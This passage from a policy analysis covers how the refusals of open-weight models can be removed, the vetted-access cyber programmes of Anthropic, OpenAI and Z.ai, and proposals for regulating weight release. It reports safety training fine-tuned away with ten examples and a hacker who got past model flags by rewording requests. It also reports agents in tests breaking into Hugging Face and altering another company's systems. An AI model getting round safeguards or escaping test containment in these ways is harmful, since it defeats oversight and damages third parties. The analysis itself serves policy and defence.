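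A lack of skill may not be much of a barrier either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run thousands more. Coding agents can increasingly do the engineering for people who couldn't do it themselves. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can make safeguards resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

The usual reply is that a temporary safeguard can still be useful. On a model well ahead of other open ones, a safeguard that held for six months would roughly double the time that defenders now get from the lag between open and closed models. Making removal harder also deters some people, since many who would spend ten minutes removing refusals would not spend months collecting specialist data.

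A weakness of the reply is that only one person may have to pay before everyone else can download the result. A $20,000 barrier is therefore effective only if nobody is willing to pay it and publish the model.

More than a thousand accounts have published uncensored models, and someone would probably remove the refusals from hardened models and publish those too. Hobbyists would have little reason to restore knowledge of dangerous biology that had been filtered out of a model's training data. Few of the people who publish uncensored models advertise them for scientific work, and a model meant for adult fiction doesn't need to know how to enhance a virus. A terrorist group might want to restore that knowledge, but it would have to find the data itself and would gain nothing by sharing the result. Filtering could therefore keep dangerous biology out of most copies in circulation, even if the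 computing needed to reverse it cost only $50.

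## Programmes that give vetted users less restricted models

A developer whose safeguards would be removed after release can still serve legitimate users by keeping the weights private, lifting some restrictions for vetted users, and monitoring what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI run permanent programmes of this kind for security work, and Z.ai ran one for two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

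Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

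On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Both reached version 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when Fable's filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers if it involves hacking and Opus 5 if it involves biology.

Security professionals outside Glasswing can now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October.

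| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

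An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a selfie. Red-team applicants must provide more evidence. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. The US government helps review every application for the top tier, though Glasswing members move into it without applying again.

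Even members in the top tier do not get a helpful-only model. Anthropic forbids all members to use the models for extortion, mass destruction of data or denial-of-service attacks, or to make any request with a stated malicious intent. It also warns approved users to expect some mistaken refusals. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and automated systems check the stored data for harmful content.

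### OpenAI's second gate

OpenAI admitted more people sooner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company was expanding its programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with requests about one published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write code demonstrating the flaw. For a verified user, the same model wrote the code but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as penetration testing, ran the live test.

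In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that run outside the model, and Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced security requests each version completed.

| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
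| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

For these requests, passing the first check gave defenders almost no benefit. OpenAI designed the test around tasks such as building chains of exploits, so the figures are a poor guide to the everyday security work that Blue is meant for. But they matter to specialists who have to reproduce attacks, and they show how much hacking work a capable model's own refusals can block. No open-weight model in the earlier tests refused nearly as much of this work.

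In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool to get round a Mac's password protection and decrypt a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, even with Blue access, but GPT-5.6-Cyber supplies it. The tool is much like the password-stealing code that Abliteration's AI agreed to write, but OpenAI's customer has passed an identity check and signed a legal statement, and OpenAI monitors the account.

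Individuals can't apply for Red. OpenAI says that since November, Blue access has not reduced the safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. An independent researcher therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models, while an organisation with Red access gets fewer refusals on the newest ones. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red.

OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have combined, and that Google fixed the vulnerability OpenAI reported. It also reports more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI's own staff found the flaws and OpenAI chose the testimonial, so neither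 shows what typical programme members have achieved.

Vetting users doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face while running in a test. OpenAI now advises Daybreak members to keep their agents away from production systems and the open internet.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai initially reserved GLM-5.3's sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A copy of the application form, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, invites applications from organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology. The restrictions ended when Z.ai published the model's weights.

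Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, because Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. Still, the delay shows that a company committed to open weights can hold them back briefly.

Defenders probably could not do much in that time. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A partner who found one on the first day might have had a patch just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it. Software companies usually allow 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it.

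Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. It published the list of flaws on the day it announced GLM-5.3, so the figure doesn't measure what partners achieved during the two weeks. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, but the published model refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks.

### Thousands of flaws found, hundreds fixed

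Glasswing has produced far more public evidence. By late May, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 400 of these. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

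*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (November 2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed.

These counts cover different software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger includes only flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to repair its own products, the ledger doesn't include those repairs. We therefore can't tell from the 217 fixes how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws remain unfixed.

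The total of 37,966 is also a poor basis for a success rate, because it counts everything the models flagged, including items the projects' maintainers hadn't been told about. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to them by 2 November. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 percent of those reported.

Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, but its ledger marks 217 findings as patched, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in September, when the figures were 421 and 202. Over the next two months the dashboard gained 208 patches and the ledger gained 15, so VulnCheck's claim that repairs had almost stopped depends on which record is right. The ledger may lag behind, since Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure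 period ends.

Even the higher figure is low, partly because of the quality of the reports. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without that review. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity also found that Claude rated the severity of 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

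In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this in the ledger by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding, so outsiders can check later that it hasn't changed the details. Until Anthropic releases those details, outsiders can't judge most of the findings for themselves.

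The larger problem is a shortage of people to check and repair code. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Giving more people an unrestricted model, either through vetting or by letting them remove the safeguards from an open one, would produce more reports without providing more people to handle them.

Companies fixing their own code have moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, so they didn't need Mythos. The count doesn't show how severe the flaws were, and many were probably easier to find than those Mythos found. Still, the result suggests that many defenders gain more from a good ordinary model and control over their own code than from fewer refusals.

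### Small and foreign defenders

Glasswing originally favoured organisations that millions of people depend on. That is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model, but it left out almost everyone else. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

The October tiers answer much of this objection. A bug hunter working alone can apply for access to Mythos and may get a decision in two days, but can't get permission to develop exploits. Anthropic also offers ways to benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can't easily steer the model towards an attack. On this basis, the company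 has put Mythos into its own scanning product and is helping security companies build it into theirs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans for open-source projects.

A security firm that works for clients needs a separate approval from Anthropic for each service. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to use Daybreak for customers, but has a partner programme for firms that want to do so. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can build the models into their products. A small clinic might therefore get protection more easily through a large vendor than through the local consultant it already employs.

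Foreign defenders face a further obstacle because vetting can depend on where an organisation operates as well as on what it has done. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital with an excellent security team might still be refused because it operates under a repressive government.

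### Withdrawal, delay and clients' data

Users who pass the checks can still lose access later. In June 2026 the US government issued an order on foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's models, and customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Mythos 5 Redeployment for US Critical Infrastructure Organizations* dates the start of the government's review to 12 June, three days after the launch. Mythos 5 then returned to a select group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 and apologised for the disruption.

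A defender who had built a security system around either model could have done nothing about this. Open weights don't carry that risk, but attackers can keep them too, whereas Anthropic can close the account of a member it catches misusing Mythos. A careful security team could use the hosted model for its best work and keep an open one as a backup. The backup would need open weights, but not necessarily removable refusals.

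Vetting can also be too slow. Hugging Face finished analysing its break-in within hours, so even a decision within two days would have come too late. Organisations can avoid this by applying before they need help, although some won't think of it until an attack is under way.

The objection about data is harder to answer. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default, and a client's contract may forbid a penetration tester from sharing any material with an outside company. Some large customers are exempt. For others, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while automated checks still look for misuse. This limits what Anthropic holds, but customers must still send their requests to a hosted model. A company such as Crowdfense, which won't let undisclosed flaws leave its own machines,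 would need open weights.

### Nearly equal models without a gate

Critics also argue that vetting achieves little when attackers can download something almost as good. Saxe made this case in June, after GLM-5.2 came out. Before then, criminals who used a leading model risked having the provider's logs later expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this deterred many of them. An open model they could run in private removed the deterrent, while defenders still couldn't use Mythos.

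Saxe proposes giving the best models to far more defenders, and to the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers also get access. This proposal supports easier vetting more than removable safeguards. Anthropic has since moved some way in that direction.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare, 2026), Uren expects everyone to eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker described the work as an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker could always continue by rewording the requests.

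Uren concludes that requests alone don't reveal a user's purpose, which supports checking users by other means. An identity check might not have stopped this hacker, who was careless enough to edit a CV on the server used for the attacks, but it would have attached a name to the logs.

Developers of gated models reply that vetting provides time before comparable models are public. The weights of GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, became public between four and five months after Glasswing began. In early June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so at least one arrived sooner.

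By the September check, maintainers of open-source projects had patched 421 of the reported flaws, by Anthropic's count, while the models had flagged more than 26,000 possible ones. Glasswing's partners had also fixed others, including 271 by Mozilla. The head start therefore removed some dangerous flaws before attackers had a comparable open model, but left far more for them to find.

Vetting users of Mythos 5 was still useful after the release of GLM-5.3, an open model, because Mythos 5 was much more capable. If open models ever catch up completely, vetting will stop protecting anyone, but failing it will also matter less to defenders, because they could use an open model instead.

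### Defence, datasets and safety research

These programmes now serve organisations that defend their own systems fairly well, giving them models more capable than any open one, with many of the refusals removed. Lone specialists who need to build exploits and people who can't send their work to a provider are served much less well. Anthropic and OpenAI could show how large these groups are by publishing how many applicants they refuse and why.

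The security programmes barely help people who build datasets of harmful text. A filter for threats or fraud has to be trained on requests whose harmful purpose is obvious, and Anthropic forbids such requests in every tier. Most builders can manage without such a programme. An outside group that wants to build a strong filter for weapons advice does need a less restricted model, but a programme for testing computer systems won't provide it. Anthropic also has a verification programme for life sciences researchers, but it exists to support biological research, not the writing of realistic weapons advice for a filter.

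Safety researchers get even less from these programmes if they study how refusal works. Members receive only a model's answers, while an experiment like Arditi's requires access to the weights. Anthropic's separate programme for outside researchers supports the development of tests, which also require only answers. Of the three companies, only Z.ai gave researchers the weights, which it did by releasing them publicly. Anthropic or OpenAI could give a few vetted researchers access to their weights in a secure setting, as Thinking Machines has proposed. Until developers do this, researchers who want to switch off refusal inside a model will mostly have to use open-weight models.

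## Proposed rules for releasing open weights

Vetted access can also be a step towards publishing a model, as it was for GLM-5.3. Several proposals would make such steps a general rule for deciding when, if ever, to release weights. Because safeguards can be removed, some would delay publication until a model without them could do less harm, some would give the weights only to approved people, and one would control the computers that run the model. None would preserve the ability to remove safeguards without permission as a benefit in itself.

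### Widening access in steps

Thinking Machines considers how dangerous a model is, including with its refusals removed, and how well prepared everyone else is. Preparedness can improve, so a model that is too risky to publish today may be safe enough once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. The company would therefore start by giving API access to a limited group, such as vetted defenders, and then open monitored access to the public. Next, it could offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain a model on the provider's computers, and then release the weights.

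At each point the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might never reach the last one. The early steps are meant to produce evidence and give defenders time. Monitoring public use of a model could reveal kinds of misuse that would grow once the controls were removed. But this evidence will be incomplete, because a criminal who expects the weights to be released soon has little reason to misuse the monitored version first.

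Thinking Machines says it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes in a model's capability or accessibility should halt the process, or how to measure preparedness. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until it does, two developers could follow the same approach with the same model, and one might publish the weights in a month while the other never does.

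### What hosted fine-tuning would give researchers

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer supplies training examples and decides how the training runs. The provider's machines adjust a copy of the weights, and the customer uses the altered model over the internet. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, so it would benefit if hosted fine-tuning became a standard stage of release.

Customers may be able to train away a model's refusals through a provider's fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to weaken a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Removable safeguards are therefore not unique to open-weight models. But a provider can screen the training examples, monitor the altered model and close the customer's account. If it keeps the altered weights on its servers,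 the customer can't publish them for others to download.

The table compares what a user could do at three levels of access.

| | Ordinary API | Hosted fine-tuning | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to stop refusing | No | If the provider allows it | Yes |
| Study the model's internal activity | No | Only with separate white-box access | Yes |
| Keep data on the user's own machines | No | No | Yes |
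| Give others a copy of the altered model | No | No, if the provider keeps the weights | Yes |
| Lose access after misuse | Yes | Yes | No |

Much of the safety research described earlier would be possible with hosted fine-tuning. FAR.AI could retrain a model to stop refusing requests and then measure its knowledge. A dataset builder could retrain one to write harmful examples for a filter. Defenders could also teach a model new skills. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government contest for automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

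Researchers would still lose some things with hosted fine-tuning. It allows only retraining, which in FAR.AI's tests harmed models' general abilities more than editing the weights directly did. An experiment like Arditi's would need separate white-box access. A team that built a filter through hosted fine-tuning couldn't give it to a hospital to run on the hospital's own computers. Companies that can't send their material outside would gain nothing.

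A provider that maintains its guardrails would also have to relax them for anyone who wanted to study their removal. For that work, hosted fine-tuning is another form of vetted access, though it gives approved researchers more freedom. A group such as Tech Against Terrorism would still need permission from the company it wanted to test.

### Openness in proportion to safety

Under Thinking Machines' approach, the developer judges its own evidence. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, object to leaving release decisions to companies. They note that Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might raise the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. General tests don't measure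 help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing their risks.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also make a similar criticism of gpt-oss. They think OpenAI's worst-case tests were sensible, but object that the company had no outside oversight and compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing.

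Their alternative is to tighten the conditions for release as models become more dangerous. Anyone could still download most models. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to its medical data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't expose the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

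Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for government AI safety institutes to set with specialists in fields such as biology. To show why specialists matter, they compare reports on biological misuse by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies studied specialised design tools and recommended less urgency than RAND, which studied general language models. An institute that set a single threshold for biology could easily miss such differences.

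Verified downloads would let approved safety researchers do more than hosted fine-tuning does, because they could switch off a model's refusals and examine the modified model's internals. But a single approved user could leak the weights, and nobody could recall them. Controlled white-box access would give such researchers much of the same freedom without giving them copies.

Özcan and colleagues also mention an early idea for encrypting a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it. If this worked, a developer could let everyone run the model while controlling who could remove its refusals. A clinic that wanted to adapt the model to its own notes would presumably need a key too. The scheme would also have to withstand the kinds of attacks that have defeated other tamper-resistant safeguards.

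### Controls in the chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that withholding weights can shift risk to places where misuse is harder to see. Few countries can train an advanced model. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Open weights let other countries run and adapt AI without depending on a foreign provider. If developers withhold them, Gomes expects some people to turn to unapproved tools or to suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

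Gomes supports this with evidence about other restrictions. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips despite export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade controls, but neither measures what happens when a developer withholds weights. Withholding weights can also count as a success if it drives attackers to a less capable model.

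The argument is narrower than the title suggests. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to restrictions that offer people no supervised alternative. One alternative in the paper is subsidised, monitored cloud access, which is similar to Thinking Machines' hosted stages.

Gomes would prefer to publish weights widely and put the controls in hardware. New AI chips would have a tamper-proof enclosure and a small extra processor to verify that their users were following agreed rules. Gomes proposes starting with three:

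- The chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on verified hardware, to prevent unauthorised copies.
- The chips would report regularly to an oversight body and lose some of their abilities if they missed a report.

The training records would do little to stop people from removing safeguards. Gomes criticises laws based on computing power because doing so takes very little of it, and the same criticism applies to recording only large training runs. Safeguards can also be removed by editing the weights directly, which involves no training run.

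Restricting a model to verified hardware could do more, but it is hard to reconcile with open weights, which people can now run on any suitable machine. The chips would also have to detect and block copies with their safeguards removed, which the three rules don't require.

Gomes acknowledges that older chips without these controls would remain in use for years. Governments could also abuse the controls to shut down computing they disliked. To guard against this, Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any restriction, letting independent auditors inspect the records, and having the rules expire unless renewed.

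### The American exemption

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The White House settled the details in August but hadn't published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the plan.

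Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the policy would not apply to open-weight models. But Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models.

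The US government offered to review closed models, which their developers can later correct or withdraw, but exempted open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse them from safety testing.

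The government could test what an open model can do after its refusals are removed, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did with theirs. This answers the argument for the exemption that there is no point in reviewing safeguards users can delete. MacCarthy's reply is that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them, or get round them by training another model on their answers. That reply is weaker, because the provider of a closed model can look for such activity and stop it.

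Some dangers also arise without anyone removing safeguards. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy points out that publishing them would not make a similar accident less likely, so the new version needs the same testing.

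He would go further and ban models that fail. The government would enforce the ban through the sites that host models and the cloud companies that run them. Determined attackers might still find copies, but he compares the ban to laws against guns and other harmful goods, which governments keep even though some people break them.

### What changed in the autumn

American policy has become more demanding since August, though it still relies heavily on cooperation. On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence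 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

It isn't clear whether the exemption for open models survived these changes, or whether the auditors must test models with their refusals removed. The independence of government testing is also in doubt. CAISI, which tested GLM-5.2, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. This is a problem for schemes like Özcan and colleagues', in which a safety institute would decide whether a politically popular model was too dangerous to publish.

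Congress is considering three bills that would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the strongest, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The power to block an open-weight model is useful only before its weights are published, so advance approval matters more for open models than for closed ones. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2, so developers could publish many more models in that time. Congress is also advancing a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances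 new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### What European law asks

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model is classed as having "systemic risk". Models in that class are subject to the Act's most substantial obligations. The class includes models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

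A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recommends core safety measures for open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor a model once people download it, the code puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code.

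European law has much less effect on the people who remove refusals. Gomes explains that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing safeguards uses too little computing power to count as significant. Many models small enough to run at home also fall below the threshold for systemic risk.

A separate EU directive on product liability might apply to companies that sell models with the safeguards removed, because it treats a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so most hobbyists who publish such models are probably exempt.

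### One model under different rules

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and wants to publish the weights. The model declines most requests to carry out attacks, but with its refusals removed it scores 70 percent on ExploitBench, a browser-hacking test. GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on the same test, and the closed Mythos 5 scored 78. In biology, the model adds nothing to what people can already download. The hypothetical model's figures are invented, and the table shows how each approach would probably treat it.

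| Approach | Likely decision | When the public could remove the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Vetted defenders first, then monitored access and hosted fine-tuning | Once defenders are ready or an equally capable open model exists |
| Özcan and colleagues | If it exceeds the hacking threshold, downloads for verified researchers only | Only if the institutes later judge open release safe |
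| Gomes | Publish for verified chips, with supervised access in the meantime | On publication, but the model would run only on those chips |
| US review as of August | No review, because the weights would be open | On release day |
| MacCarthy | Government review, and a ban if the model fails | On release day if it passes |
| EU AI Act | The developer meets the systemic-risk duties, then decides | On release day |

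Under the American exemption, the government could examine the model for up to 30 days if the company kept it closed, but the company could avoid that review by publishing the weights. MacCarthy's proposal would close that gap, but the model could still pass if reviewers tested it only as supplied, because it refuses most attacks.

Thinking Machines and Özcan et al. would both hold the model back at first, but they might disagree if a competitor later published an equally capable one. Releasing this model would then add little risk, so Thinking Machines' approach would probably allow it, whereas a fixed threshold would still forbid it.

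Neither approach would delay the model because of biology. Hacking skill is hard to filter out, so the company has to rely on controlling access. Staged release seems best for this model because defenders could use it before attackers can, while it is still ahead of other open models. But outside testers should judge whether it is ready for the next stage, since the company has an interest in publishing it.

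### If only some countries have rules

Critics of binding rules usually object that attackers will download models from countries without such rules. MacCarthy quotes the AI journalist Tony Peng as saying that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. This is a serious objection because the most capable open models in the hacking tests, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are both Chinese.

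The effect of a national rule, like that of a single developer's decision to withhold weights, depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of open models elsewhere. Holding back the American model in the example would delay attackers until a foreign developer published one that scored about 70 percent. Z.ai's models improved by about 30 points between June and August on the available scores, so that could take a month or two, or longer if the remaining flaws are harder to exploit. A country acting alone should therefore restrict only models that are clearly ahead of every open model elsewhere.

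MacCarthy proposes applying the rules to foreign models too, as a condition of access to the American market. Most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This would work best for the largest models, which few people can run at home, and less well for smaller models or against attackers who use foreign hosts and cloud companies.

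Gomes compares open weights to strong encryption, whose export the United States failed to restrict in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code. The comparison holds for copying weights but not for running them, because the most capable models need expensive machines, while encryption runs on almost any computer. Governments could therefore control access to those machines as well as the release of weights.

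Cooperation between countries would address the objection more fully. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could agree on narrow, technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because they already work together against online scams and child abuse networks. Özcan and colleagues want national safety institutes to align their tests. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one leading Chinese developer will hold weights back for safety reasons without a foreign law requiring it.
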